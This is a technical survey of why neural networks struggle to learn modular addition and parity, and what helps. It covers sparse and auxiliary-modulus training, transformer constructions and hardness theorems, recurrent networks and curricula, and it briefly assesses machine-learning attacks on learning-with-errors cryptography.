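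Huang and Li also prove that, with about q training examples, any sine network of fixed width that fits them all will do well on new inputs. They do not prove that gradient descent can find such a network, and the flat loss landscape in Shamir's cosine example is a reason not to assume it can. In Huang and Li's experiments, sine networks consistently generalised better than ReLU networks and stayed nearly perfect on sums much longer than those in training.

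Modular addition is hard to learn with ordinary training because the running sum *wraps around*, restarting from zero each time it passes q. Sixteen random numbers below 257 add up to about 2,048 on average, so with q = 257 the sum usually wraps around 5 to 10 times. Plain addition is linear and easy to learn, whereas the remainder rises and drops again with every wrap.

### Training on sparse examples

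Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, made some of the training sums shorter. Their four-layer transformer takes each number as a point on the circle and outputs a point as its answer. For each example, they filled n of the N entries with random numbers and set the rest to zero, choosing n with probability proportional to 1/√(N − n + 1). For N = 16, about 15% of the examples have all 16 entries filled, and about 16% have at most four. Under uniform sampling, sums of four or fewer nonzero numbers almost never occur.

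The loss also includes a new penalty that becomes infinite at the centre of the circle and is smallest on the circle itself. Without it, training can get stuck with the network predicting the centre, because that prediction minimises squared error when the network has learned nothing about the answer.

Training with sparse examples and a modified loss raised the share of test answers within 0.5% of q from 1.3% to 99.8% for N = 16 and q = 257. The test inputs were uniformly random in both cases. For N = 128 and q = 974,269, the share was 93.3%. The sparse examples account for nearly all of the improvement. With sparse examples and ordinary squared loss, the network reached 99.9% for N = 16 and q = 257, slightly more than with the modified loss.

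This measure counts an answer as correct if its error is at most 0.5% of q. For q = 257, that is 1.3, so an answer that is off by one still counts, and a random guess succeeds 1.2% of the time. The original 1.3% was therefore chance, and 99.8% is close to exact accuracy. For q = 974,269, the answer may be off by 4,871 either way, so 9,743 different answers count as correct. The network has learned the sum's position on the circle to within 1.8°, but not its last digits. By this measure, a larger modulus hardly makes the task harder, because it only puts more points on the same circle.

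The network learned short sums before long ones, which fits the idea that it builds on the easy cases. How easy a sum is seems to depend more on how many entries vary unpredictably than on how many times the sum wraps around. Saxena and colleagues got similar results when they filled the unused entries with an arbitrary fixed number. For q = 257 they used 160, which is larger than the average random entry, so these sums wrapped around more often than sums of uniformly random entries.

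### An auxiliary modulus

Sparse training has a possible drawback called *covariate shift*, meaning that the training inputs come from a different distribution than the test inputs, even though the rule is the same. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the average loss is at most δ on the sparse distribution but at least ε on inputs without zeros, the gap between test and training loss is at least ε(1 − 1/q)^N − δ. This lower bound is large only if ε is large. For N = 16 and q = 257, about one sparse example in seven has no zeros, so ε cannot exceed about 7δ. For N = 128 and a large modulus, the limit is about 21δ.

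The sparse method was fragile in tests. With N = 8 and q = 97, removing the transformer's bias terms reduced exact accuracy from 74.9% to 1.2%.

Kikuchi and colleagues keep the inputs uniform and change some of the labels instead. With probability r, the network must give the sum modulo Kq rather than modulo q, where K is a whole number such as 6. The remainder modulo Kq determines the remainder modulo q. For example, if q = 10, K = 5 and the sum is 73, the remainder modulo 50 is 23, which gives 3 modulo 10. In the version that uses circles, the network has a second input and output circle, on which the angle increases K times more slowly as the number grows.

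The slow circle restores a partial signal, so a learner can improve its predictions one term at a time. Suppose the learner knows only one of 16 terms. On the ordinary circle, the average position of the answer is exactly at the centre, whatever the known term is. On the slow circle with K = 8, the average position is about 68% of the way from the centre to the edge, in a direction that rotates as the known term changes. With 64 terms, this distance falls to about 20%, which is a weaker but still usable signal.

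The exact results favour the new method. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for N = 64, with the circle representation:

| Modulus q | Auxiliary modulus, 100,000 examples | Sparse, 100,000 examples | Auxiliary modulus, 1 million | Sparse, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 83.2 | 0.9 | 97.4 | 58.7 |
| 257 | 43.2 | 0.3 | 81.1 | 23.4 |
| 433 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 53.8 | 11.4 |

Exact accuracy falls quickly as q grows, which the tolerance measure conceals.

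For q = 974,269, the abstract reports that the auxiliary modulus reached 97.0% accuracy within a 5% tolerance at N = 64 from 100,000 examples, against 9.5% for the sparse method. The paper's results table instead lists those two figures under N = 128 and a million examples, and gives 97.8% against 55.8% for N = 64 and a million examples. The stated tolerance is also doubtful. A random guess would fall within 5% of q from the answer about 10% of the time, yet the table contains sparse results as low as 3.9%, so the real tolerance may have been tighter. The auxiliary modulus does better than the sparse method throughout, but the exact figures need checking.

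Part of the advantage is faster training rather than a smaller need for data. Kikuchi and colleagues made ten passes over each training set, so training on 100,000 examples took only 4,000 steps. Saxena and colleagues had made 1,000 passes over 100,000 sparse examples, and for N = 64 and q = 257 their network's error was within 0.5% of q on 95.7% of test inputs. So the sparse method can work with 100,000 examples if it trains for long enough.

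### Why the hardness theorems still hold

In these successes every coefficient is 1, so Yang's bound and the variance theorems do not apply. Even if it applied, Yang's bound for two terms and q = 97 would be only about 10, too small to be an obstacle. The basic transformers also have no information about input order, so they treat every term alike. They have to learn one way of handling a number and apply it N times.

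Abbe and Boix-Adserà's theorem covers sums without unknown coefficients, but it assumes uniform inputs and labels that give only the remainder. Sparse training changes the input distribution, and the auxiliary modulus changes the labels. Without either change, Saxena and colleagues' network stayed at chance. This result is consistent with the theorem but does not confirm it, because the theorem assumes a different kind of network and noisy labels.

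The auxiliary modulus also requires extra information, because the trainer has to know how many times the original sum wrapped around to compute the sum modulo Kq. Someone who generates the data from a known rule can work out this count, but it cannot be recovered from the remainders alone.

### Attacks on learning with errors

That difference matters in cryptography. Several new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers are based on a problem called *learning with errors* (LWE). An attacker sees many lists of N uniformly random numbers, each with its weighted sum modulo q plus a small random error, and tries to recover the secret weights. If the weights are all 0 or 1, each sum adds up an unknown subset of the list, so LWE resembles noisy parity with a larger modulus.

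A machine-learning attack trains a network to predict the sums and then extracts the secret from the network. Even low accuracy can be enough. According to Saxena and colleagues, earlier attacks of this type worked only when the network effectively had to add three numbers or fewer. They tested their own version on secrets with a few 1s, using 30 million examples and 20 random starts for each setting:

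| Length of secret (N) | Number of 1s | Possible secrets | Runs that recovered the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 75 million | 15–20% |
| 128 | 5 | 265 million | 10–15% |
| 256 | 4 | 175 million | 10–15% |

The ranges cover four moduli, including 3,329, which the Kyber encryption standard uses. No run succeeded with ordinary squared loss, so the modified loss was essential here.

Saxena and colleagues describe this as doubling the difficulty of the secrets that such attacks can recover, but their test data contained no errors. Without errors, Gaussian elimination modulo a prime finds the secret from little more than N examples, and a computer could also try all the possible secrets in the table. Based on earlier experiments, the researchers expect the attack to work on data with errors, but they did not test this. Practical systems also use longer secrets, for example with N = 512.

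## Parity in transformers and recurrent networks

A fully connected network has separate weights for each input bit. Transformers and recurrent networks apply the same weights at every position in a sequence. This weight sharing is part of their *inductive bias*, the tendency to learn some functions more easily than others. Transformers and recurrent networks can both represent the parity of all the bits in a string, but recurrent networks usually learn it easily, while transformers have difficulty learning it on long inputs.

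### Attention and sensitivity

A transformer turns each input symbol into a vector and adds a *positional encoding* that depends on the symbol's place in the sequence. Each layer updates these vectors in two stages. In the attention stage, each position receives a weighted average of the vectors at all positions, or only at earlier ones in the "causal" version that language models use. The layer scores each position and applies softmax, which makes the weights proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Several *heads* can compute different averages in parallel. Then a small ReLU network processes each position separately.

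The attention weights add up to 1, so a head averages its inputs rather than summing them. If it spreads its weight evenly over d bits, flipping one bit changes the average by only 1/d. To compute parity, the network must turn that small change into the opposite answer.

The *sensitivity* of a function at a given input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. *Average sensitivity* is the mean over all inputs. The parity of d bits has sensitivity d at every input. The majority function is 1 when more than half the bits are 1, so a single flip changes it only near a tie. With three bits, majority has sensitivity 0 at 000 and 111 and sensitivity 2 at the other six inputs, so its average is 1.5, compared with 3 for parity. With 101 bits, majority's average is about 8, compared with 101 for parity. Majority's average sensitivity grows like √d.

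For a function with values +1 and −1, average sensitivity also equals the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients, each multiplied by the number of bits in its subset. Full parity has the highest possible average sensitivity because its only nonzero coefficient belongs to the set of all d bits.

### Early limits and a two-layer construction

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no transformer with *hard attention* can compute parity for every input length. In hard attention, each head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score. Hahn's proof fixes a small fraction of the input bits at values that make the heads attend to them. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with input length. On a long enough input, flipping some unfixed bit changes the parity but not the output,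 so the network gets at least one of the two strings wrong.

The proof does not apply to every task that needs memory. Checking that a string contains only 1s also takes a machine with two states, but one attention head can do it by looking for a 0, since a single 0 makes the answer no.

For ordinary softmax attention, Hahn proved a weaker limit. Under certain smoothness assumptions, flipping one bit changes the output by at most a constant divided by the input length d. The network can still be right every time, but its confidence must approach 50% as the input gets longer.

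Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a two-layer transformer that behaves in this way. Let s be the number of 1s and n the number of positions, including one extra symbol at which the network gives its answer. The construction has three steps:

1. The first layer gives every position equal weight, which yields the average s/n.
2. The positional encoding at position i contains i/n. Three ReLU units compare i/n with s/n and output 1/n if i = s, and 0 otherwise. This marks the position whose number equals the count.
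3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd or even.

When n is even, the final score is 2·tanh(c)/n² for odd counts and −2·tanh(c)/n² for even counts, where c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With n = 100 positions and c = 1, the score for an odd count is 0.00015, so the network assigns a probability of only 50.004% to the right answer. It still had perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

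*Layer normalisation* can restore the confidence. It subtracts each vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which can enlarge a tiny signal to any chosen size. In practice, programmers add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the amplification.

### How many layers parity needs

In the two-layer construction, the encoding i/n depends on the total length of the input, which is unavailable to most positions in a causal transformer. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removed this dependence by using a third layer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gave a two-layer version for causal transformers, but with hard attention and ε set to zero. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gave a four-layer construction without these restrictions and proved that one layer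 is not enough.

| Construction | Layers | Least realistic requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | Encoding depends on the input's length |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | Every position has access to all the others, and the encoding may grow without a known limit |
| *The Transformer Cookbook* | 2 | Hard attention, and layer normalisation with ε = 0 |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | Encoding grows like a power of the position |

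The proof for one layer uses average sensitivity. A softmax average is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums with one term per input bit. Each term depends only on its own bit, so both sums are linear in the bits. The rest of the layer is a fixed ReLU network, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree. By a 2014 theorem of Daniel Kane, the average sensitivity of each sign is at most √d times a power of log d, where d is the number of input bits. Parity's average sensitivity is d, which exceeds this limit once the input is long enough.

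The limit is nearly the best possible, because one layer can compute majority. It also applies only if the transformer's size stays fixed as the input grows. If the width can grow too, one layer is enough for parity. Attention computes the average s/d, and about d ReLU units compute the zigzag from the first section.

In the four-layer construction, the main argument requires the number of 1s to be at least one and at most a small fraction of d. The first layer arranges this by dividing the positions into a fixed, even number of interleaved groups and adding an extra 1 to each. The extra 1s cancel in the total parity. The remaining layers process the groups in parallel:

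- The second layer gives each 1 a weight of 1 and each 0 a much smaller weight, which produces a number that depends on 1/s, where s is now the count in the group.
- The third layer uses this number to compute a weighted average of the tenth powers of the positions. The result is roughly d¹⁰ times a smooth function of 1/s, which greatly magnifies the difference between neighbouring counts.
- The fourth layer turns the result into attention scores that peak at position s, ahead of every other position by an amount of order d⁶. Almost all the weight then falls on position s, where the encoding contains +1 or −1 according to whether s is even or odd.

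The last ReLU stage combines the parities of the groups. Unlike the score in Chiang and Cholak's basic construction, this signal does not fade as the input gets longer. But the encoding contains terms on the order of 10³⁰ at position 1,000, so the construction is more realistic than its predecessors but still not realistic. It shows that suitable weights exist and gives no reason to expect training to find them.

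### Why the solutions are fragile

Chiang and Cholak tried to train transformers with the same number of layers and heads as their construction. None learned parity under any settings they tried. They then varied the single weight in the constructed solution that feeds the count into the average. The loss oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent would have trouble returning to the solution even from a small distance away. On a string with 500 ones, for example, raising that weight by 0.2% turns the count into 501 and reverses the answer.

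Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that every transformer that computes parity on long inputs has this problem. They measure *sharpness* by moving all the weights, apart from the positional encodings, a small distance in a random direction and averaging the squared change in the output. For a transformer with outputs of +1 and −1, the sharpness on very long inputs is at least

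average sensitivity / d,

minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. For parity the ratio is 1, the same squared change as replacing every answer by 0. For majority the ratio tends to zero, so the theorem gives no useful limit.

The proof depends on layer normalisation. A single bit has an influence of about 1/d, so a sensitive function needs strong amplification. Layer normalisation provides this only when the entries of its input vector are almost equal, with variance close to zero. A random change in the weights usually increases that variance, which sharply reduces the amplification. Very large weights can provide some of the sensitivity instead, but for any fixed transformer they stop helping once the input is long enough.

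The result is asymptotic. The change in the weights, however small, ruins the answer on sufficiently long inputs, but the theorem does not give the length at which this happens.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority and two simpler functions, using short inputs of length 4 to 30 and ten runs for each function and length. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For the other functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely increased. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin discarded all runs whose squared error stayed above 0.001, so these results do not show how often training succeeded.

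They also tested whether transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions when more than one function fits the training data. They labelled the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings at random and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them. When the trained networks labelled the remaining strings, the resulting functions were less sensitive than the original random ones. New networks trained on all 1,024 labels from these less sensitive functions also had lower sharpness than networks trained on the original functions.

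Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their proof concerns the loss landscape, not the path of training, and that it covers only transformers without causal masking. To explain the training failures, one must also assume that gradient descent tends to reach flat minima or has difficulty entering narrow ones.

### Randomly chosen weights

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) ask how much of weight space computes a given function. They count an answer only if the output differs from zero by at least a fixed margin, which rules out solutions whose confidence falls toward zero as inputs get longer.

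If ε is greater than zero and the weights and encodings are bounded, no transformer in their model can compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin at all lengths. This is compatible with the constructions above because the four-layer transformer has an unbounded encoding and Chiang and Cholak's basic version has a margin that shrinks with length.

With ε = 0, amplification is unlimited, but Kövér and colleagues prove that random weights almost never make use of it. If a transformer has width D and L layers, and its weights are drawn uniformly from a bounded region, then with probability 1 it has at least

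d^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity zero for every sufficiently large d. At these inputs, no single flip changes the answer. With a width of 64 and two layers, the exponent is 10.75. Parity has no such inputs, so randomly chosen weights almost surely fail to compute it on long strings.

The same theorem applies to the function that returns the first bit of the input, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. This function has an average sensitivity of only 1, and transformers reliably learn it at moderate lengths, so the theorem cannot distinguish functions that are hard to learn at practical lengths from easy ones. The theorem also does not address how gradient descent changes the weights, although Kövér and colleagues describe parity as provably unlearnable on long enough inputs. They extend the argument from random weights to trained ones by analogy to Bayesian inference,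 in which data cannot give positive probability to a set with zero prior probability. They concede that training is not exactly Bayesian.

The experiments come closer to ordinary practice. Transformers initialized in four common ways had far more low-sensitivity inputs than the theorem guarantees. Networks trained on parity did not reach the correct pattern of sensitivities, while those trained on majority or the first bit did.

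### Generalisation bounds for direct prediction

A third approach is to study how well a transformer does on new inputs once it has fitted its training examples. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, analyse an idealised learner that keeps both its weights and its sharpness small. They build a transformer by hand for the target function and assume that the learner finds a solution that fits the training data, has weights no larger than the hand-built transformer's, and is no sharper. For full parity predicted in a single pass, their upper bound on the error grows exponentially with d, but it grows linearly if the network writes out intermediate results.

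A large upper bound does not prove that the error is large. The trained solutions had norms and sharpness about a hundred times smaller than the constructed ones, which supports the assumption but indicates that the bounds are loose. The experiments used sums of parities of one to five bits, with 8,192 training examples. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with the number of bits per parity. Five-bit parities were the largest that converged, and they took many times longer to do so than smaller ones.

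None of these three results explains why a particular run fails at, say, 30 bits, where some transformers succeed. Weak gradients may be part of the reason. When starting weights are small, attention is nearly uniform, and the output is roughly a smooth function of the average bit. Like the random hidden units discussed earlier, such a function has almost no correlation with full parity. Shoshani and Shamir proved that such signals stay weak throughout training in one-hidden-layer networks, but nobody has shown the same for transformers.

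### One bit of state

A recurrent network reads the input one symbol at a time and updates an internal state with the same weights at every step. Parity needs only one bit of state, which flips at each 1 and stays the same at each 0, so the network only has to learn the XOR of two bits, however long the string is. According to Hahn and Rofin, Bhattamishra and colleagues found in earlier experiments that recurrent models fit parity easily and also handle longer strings correctly. The most widely used recurrent model, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has gates that control what enters and leaves its state.

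LSTMs are slow to train on long sequences because each step has to wait for the one before it. Newer linear recurrent models, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, avoid this problem by making the new state a linear function of the old one, which allows a computer to combine many steps in parallel. In the simplest case, the update is

new state = a × old state + b,

where a and b may depend on the current symbol.

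The range of a determines whether this recurrence can track parity. On a string of 1s, the correct answer alternates at every step. If a lies between 0 and 1, the state either moves steadily towards a limit or keeps moving in one direction, so it cannot alternate. When a = 1, the state can count the 1s, but the output layer must then compute the parity of a growing count. If a is −1 for the symbol 1 and +1 for the symbol 0, with b = 0, the state changes sign at each 1 and stays the same at each 0, as parity requires.

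When the state is a vector, a matrix replaces the scalar *a*, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or reverses particular directions. Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2024 that linear recurrent models of finite precision cannot compute parity if these eigenvalues are all positive. The standard versions of Mamba and DeltaNet had this restriction, and both models learned parity when Grazzi and colleagues allowed negative eigenvalues. To count modulo 3, the state must cycle through three positions, which requires more than a change of sign. A 120° rotation does this, and networks trained on modular addition learn similar rotations.

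Even with the right range, training can fail. Suppose the state starts at 1, each 1 in the input multiplies it by an adjustable number a, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. After s ones the state is aˢ. With uniform bits, its correlation with parity (+1 for even, −1 for odd) is

((1 − a)/2)^d.

This is 1 at the solution, a = −1. If training starts at a = 0, the size of the slope towards the solution depends heavily on the length of the training strings:

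| Length of strings (d) | Slope at a = 0 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.0002 |
| 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Reusing one weight at every step therefore does not by itself prevent the gradient from vanishing. This simple model gets almost no training signal from a set of only 40-bit strings, but a strong signal from a set that includes very short ones. An LSTM has many more weights and a nonlinear update, so these figures do not predict its success rate. They do show why a report that a recurrent network learns parity should include the lengths of the training strings and how many random starts succeeded.

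### Inputs longer than those in training

A network can be accurate at the lengths it was trained on and still fail on longer inputs. This failure of *length generalisation* can occur even for functions that are easy to learn. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to return the first bit of strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300 and tested them on strings of length 1,000. Accuracy was imperfect in every case, and after training at length 10 it was hardly better than guessing.

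The cause is again that attention averages. Suppose the first position has a score of 3 and every other position has a score of 0. The first position then receives 69% of the weight among 10 positions but only 2% among 1,000, so the other symbols can outweigh it. Chiang and Cholak solved the problem by multiplying all the scores by the logarithm of the number of positions. With a score of 1 before multiplication, the first position keeps at least half the weight at any length. The modified transformers were perfectly accurate at length 1,000, whichever length they had trained on. In an English–Vietnamese translation system trained only on short sentences, the same change raised the BLEU score on longer ones from 11.4 to 12.4.

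This remedy helps when the answer depends on a few positions. For parity, Hahn and Rofin's theorem still applies if the first layer's scores grow in this way. Their result also implies that a transformer can compute parity at all lengths only if its weights match a solution exactly, because any small error makes the answer wrong once the input is long enough.

The linear recurrence has a milder version of this problem. If training ends at a = −0.98 instead of −1, the state has a size of 0.67 after 20 ones and 0.00004 after 500. Its sign is still correct, but a small error elsewhere in the network could now reverse the answer. A value below −1 would avoid the fading but make the state grow exponentially with the number of 1s. If a must stay between −1 and 1 to prevent this growth, only a = −1 keeps a fixed margin at every length, and a value drawn at random from that range almost surely differs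 from −1. Random weights would then fail here too by the strict standard of Kövér and colleagues, yet training can come close enough to −1 to work at very long lengths. An LSTM has a further safeguard because its nonlinear update can push the state back towards one of two stable values after each step.

### A local rule tested on a million bits

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) uses this kind of correction in a network that works like a cellular automaton. Each position in the string holds a symbol, and the same small convolutional network updates every position from the symbols nearby. After each update, the model rounds its output to the nearest permitted symbol, which removes small numerical errors before they accumulate. It repeats these two steps until the string stops changing.

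For parity, the correct symbol at each position is the parity of all the bits up to that point. Wei trained the model at length 16 in about three seconds, and it made no errors at any tested length. The tests covered 1,000 strings at each of several lengths up to 1,024, then 100 strings of length 10,000, ten of length 100,000 and one of length 1,000,000. Correct answers spread along the string by one position per update, so the number of updates grows with length, reaching 1,000,001 in the longest test, whereas a transformer uses the same number of layers at every length.

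Most of this ability comes from the design. Wei built in the restriction to nearby symbols, the use of one rule everywhere, the rounding and the repetition. The model learned the rule itself from training data that gave the correct next symbol for each local situation. It therefore only had to learn a small table equivalent to the XOR of two bits, rather than work out the rule from strings labelled only with their parity. Once every entry in that table is right and rounding removes the remaining error, the model must be correct at any length. The million-bit test therefore confirms that the program works as designed but adds little evidence about learning.

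A recurrent network trained on final answers also reuses one rule, but it has less built in, so it must discover what to store and when to flip it. Wei acknowledges that the fast training depended on having the correct single-step transitions, and that without them the model might need to learn through the whole sequence of updates, as recurrent networks do. In an experiment with a more complex automaton, Wei again trained the model on the known rule and left the harder task of discovering rules from data to future work.

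## Curricula and easier training data

Most hardness results for parity assume uniform inputs, where each bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If each bit is more likely to be +1, each relevant bit is individually correlated with the label, and a learner that relies on averages can find S one bit at a time. A *curriculum* uses such effects by arranging or mixing the training data so that a network learns easier cases first.

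### How biased bits reveal the subset

Suppose the d input bits are independent and each has mean μ, so that it is +1 with probability (1 + μ)/2. The parity of k bits then has mean μ^k. Multiplying the parity by xᵢ gives a parity of k − 1 bits if i is in S and of k + 1 bits if it isn't, with mean μ^(k−1) or μ^(k+1). The covariance between the label and a bit is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, which is μ^k·μ. So

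covariance = μ^(k−1)·(1 − μ²) if i is in S, and 0 if it isn't.

With uniform bits, μ is 0, so the covariance is zero for every bit when k is at least 2. With k = 10 and μ = 0.9, the covariance is about 0.074 for each relevant bit. A thousand examples are enough to estimate each covariance to within roughly 0.015, which is precise enough to pick out the ten relevant bits among 100, although there are 17 trillion possible sets of ten.

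This is because a bit with μ = 0.9 is −1 only 5% of the time. All ten relevant bits are +1 in 60% of the examples, and exactly one is −1 in another 32%. So when a relevant bit is −1, it usually determines the label by itself.

| Mean of each bit (μ) | Covariance, k = 10 | Covariance, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0015 | 0.0000014 |
| 0.9 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| 0.95 | 0.061 | 0.037 |
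| 0.998 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

For a fixed μ, the covariance shrinks exponentially as k grows. But a μ of about 1 − 1/k maximizes the covariance at about 0.74/k, so a suitable bias keeps the signal usable even for long parities. Too strong a bias makes nearly all inputs identical. At μ = 0.998, 90% of 100-bit inputs are all +1s.

The signal also remains when some labels are wrong. If 10% are wrong, every covariance shrinks to 0.8 times its size, and more examples make up for the loss. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) points out that noisy parity appears to be hard for every algorithm on uniform inputs but is easy on suitably biased ones.

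### Data built from the hidden subset

Daniely and Malach changed the inputs differently in an earlier theorem, in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020). They leave half of the examples uniform. In the other half, all the bits in S share one random value, while the remaining bits stay uniform. Because S has an odd number of members, the label equals the shared value on these examples. Over the whole data set, each bit in S has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and the other bits have none.

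Methods with fixed features still fail on the uniform half. If such a method has N features with values between −1 and 1, and a weight vector of length at most B, then for k ≤ d/16 its hinge loss is at least

½ − B·√N/(2^k·√2)

for at least one choice of S. With k = 25, a million features and B = 100, that is 0.498. A method that fits the shared-value half perfectly and always answers 0 on the rest has a loss of 0.5, so a million features add almost nothing.

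A network with one hidden layer can learn both halves. Its first gradient step gives some hidden units nearly equal weights on the bits in S and tiny weights on the other bits, and later steps combine these units into the parity. The guarantee is very loose. It covers a loss of ε only when d is of order k³⁴/ε⁴. Ignoring constants, that is more than 10³² input bits for k = 7 and ε = 0.1.

More importantly, generating these data requires knowing S. Even without labels, the inputs reveal S, because any two relevant bits have a correlation of 0.5 and all other pairs are uncorrelated. The theorem shows that networks can learn something that models with fixed features cannot, but it does not give a way to learn an unknown parity.

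Daniely and Malach also trained models to tell whether the sum of three handwritten digits was odd. A network with 512 hidden units reached almost 80% accuracy, while methods with fixed features barely beat chance. They chose the digits at random, so the experiment is evidence that learned features work better than fixed ones, but it does not test the modified distribution.

### Biased inputs first, uniform inputs second

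Giving every bit the same bias requires no knowledge of S. But a network that trains only on biased inputs may fail on uniform ones because of covariate shift, as with sparse modular sums. With 100 bits and μ = 0.95, biased inputs contain 2.5 entries of −1 on average, compared with 50 for uniform inputs.

Cornacchia and Mossel therefore train in two phases, first on biased inputs until the network fits them, then on uniform inputs. They tested this on a parity of 20 bits out of 100, using a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, squared loss and batches of 1,024. With μ = 0.95 in the first phase, the network learned the parity in 16,000 epochs. Its error on uniform inputs stayed at chance during the first phase and dropped quickly to zero in the second. Without the curriculum, the network was still at chance after 25,000 epochs. This is unsurprising, since there are about 5 × 10²⁰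 possible subsets of 20 bits.

They also prove that training with this kind of curriculum takes only polynomial time, even when k grows with d. In the proof, one large batch of biased inputs sets the first layer, and uniform inputs then train the output weights. With the ordinary hinge loss, training takes on the order of d¹⁹ operations. For 100 bits that is 10³⁸, more than the number of possible inputs, so the result is useful only for describing how computation grows with d. With a *covariance loss*, which subtracts the averages from the labels and outputs before comparing them, the number of operations falls to about d³k⁸. For 20 bits out of 100, this is around 3 × 10¹⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both proofs use starting weights and learning rates chosen to suit the analysis.

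The choice of bias μ affects training time. On a parity of 10 bits out of 100, training took more than 100,000 steps when μ was near 0 or when it was 0.998 or −0.998. The covariance formula predicts a weak signal in both cases.

The bias can differ from bit to bit. In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) shift the mean of each bit by a random amount and prove that SGD on a one-hidden-layer ReLU network can then learn any function of a few bits from about d² examples. For a parity, the covariance with a relevant bit becomes (1 − μᵢ²) times the product of the other relevant bits' means, which is almost never exactly zero. This covariance shrinks as k grows. If the means are uniform between −1 and 1, each extra relevant bit typically reduces it to about 37% of its previous size. Random biases therefore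 suit targets that depend on few bits, but a long parity needs a bias matched to its length.

### The same examples in a different order

In these experiments, the networks with and without the curriculum were trained on different data. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) instead compares two ways of using the same pool of examples. A small fraction ρ of the examples are *sparse*, meaning that most of their entries are +1, and the rest are uniform. Standard training draws batches from the whole pool. The curriculum trains first on only the sparse examples, identified by counting their −1s, and then on the whole pool.

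Shuffling weakens the signal from the sparse examples because a gradient is an average over examples. If one example in a hundred is sparse, the signal is a hundred times smaller than it would be with sparse examples alone, while the sampling noise stays about the same.

For a fixed k of at least 6 and ρ below about d⁻⁴, Abbe and colleagues prove that training takes on the order of d steps with the curriculum and at least about d² on shuffled data. The lower bound covers fully connected networks of about the same size whose starting weights treat all inputs alike. Like several of the earlier lower bounds, it applies only to training with added noise, and it assumes batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples. For 100 bits, at most about one example in 100 million would be sparse, and each batch would need at least about 10¹⁶ examples. The gap between d and d² steps is far smaller than the gap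 between learning a long parity and not learning it at all.

Their experiments are more informative about practical sizes. The target was a parity of 5 bits out of 100, and μ was 0.98 for the sparse examples. The network had four hidden layers, all trained together with batches of 64. When sparse examples were very rare, standard training needed a million examples, which is also enough to learn this parity from uniform inputs alone. The curriculum reduced the number of examples needed, most of all at ρ = 0.01. With a constant supply of fresh data, the number of steps needed under the curriculum did not depend on ρ, whereas standard training took more steps as ρ fell.

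The benefit disappeared in other settings. At ρ = 0.5 the curriculum hurt, perhaps because shuffled batches already contained plenty of sparse examples. At μ = 0.02 it made no difference, because the "sparse" inputs were almost uniform.

The curriculum gave mixed results on targets with more than one product. It helped with x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆. When the second product was x₆x₇…x₁₁, it helped the network learn the five-bit product but not the six-bit one. It hardly helped with ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₂…x₆). Abbe and colleagues conclude that their method mostly speeds up learning of the shortest product, and suggest that longer ones may need further phases.

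### Flipping one bit at a time

A learner that can query the label of any input doesn't need a curriculum to learn a parity. It can query the input with +1 everywhere, then flip each bit in turn and query again. The label changes exactly when the parity includes the flipped bit, so 101 labels are enough to identify any parity on 100 bits.

Sparse training data come close to providing the answers to these questions. With 100 bits and μ = 0.98, 37% of the inputs contain exactly one −1, and the label of such an input shows whether that bit belongs to S. On average, it takes about 1,400 sparse examples for every bit to be the only −1 at least once. A pool of 100,000 examples with ρ = 0.01 contains about 1,000 sparse ones.

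Finding S therefore depends mostly on the choice of inputs. Uniform examples also determine S, as Gaussian elimination shows, but sparse examples let averages detect it. The network compares single bits with the label without being programmed to do so. It must also keep its weights on the relevant bits when the inputs change, and learn how to combine those bits on inputs where about half of them are −1.

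The curriculum designer also needs some prior knowledge. Starting with sparse inputs is a good choice only if they follow the same rule as the others. Cornacchia and Mossel construct a class of targets, called *Hamming mixtures*, in which they don't. The label is the parity of one subset of the input coordinates when the share of +1s in the input is below a threshold, and the parity of a separate subset when it is above.

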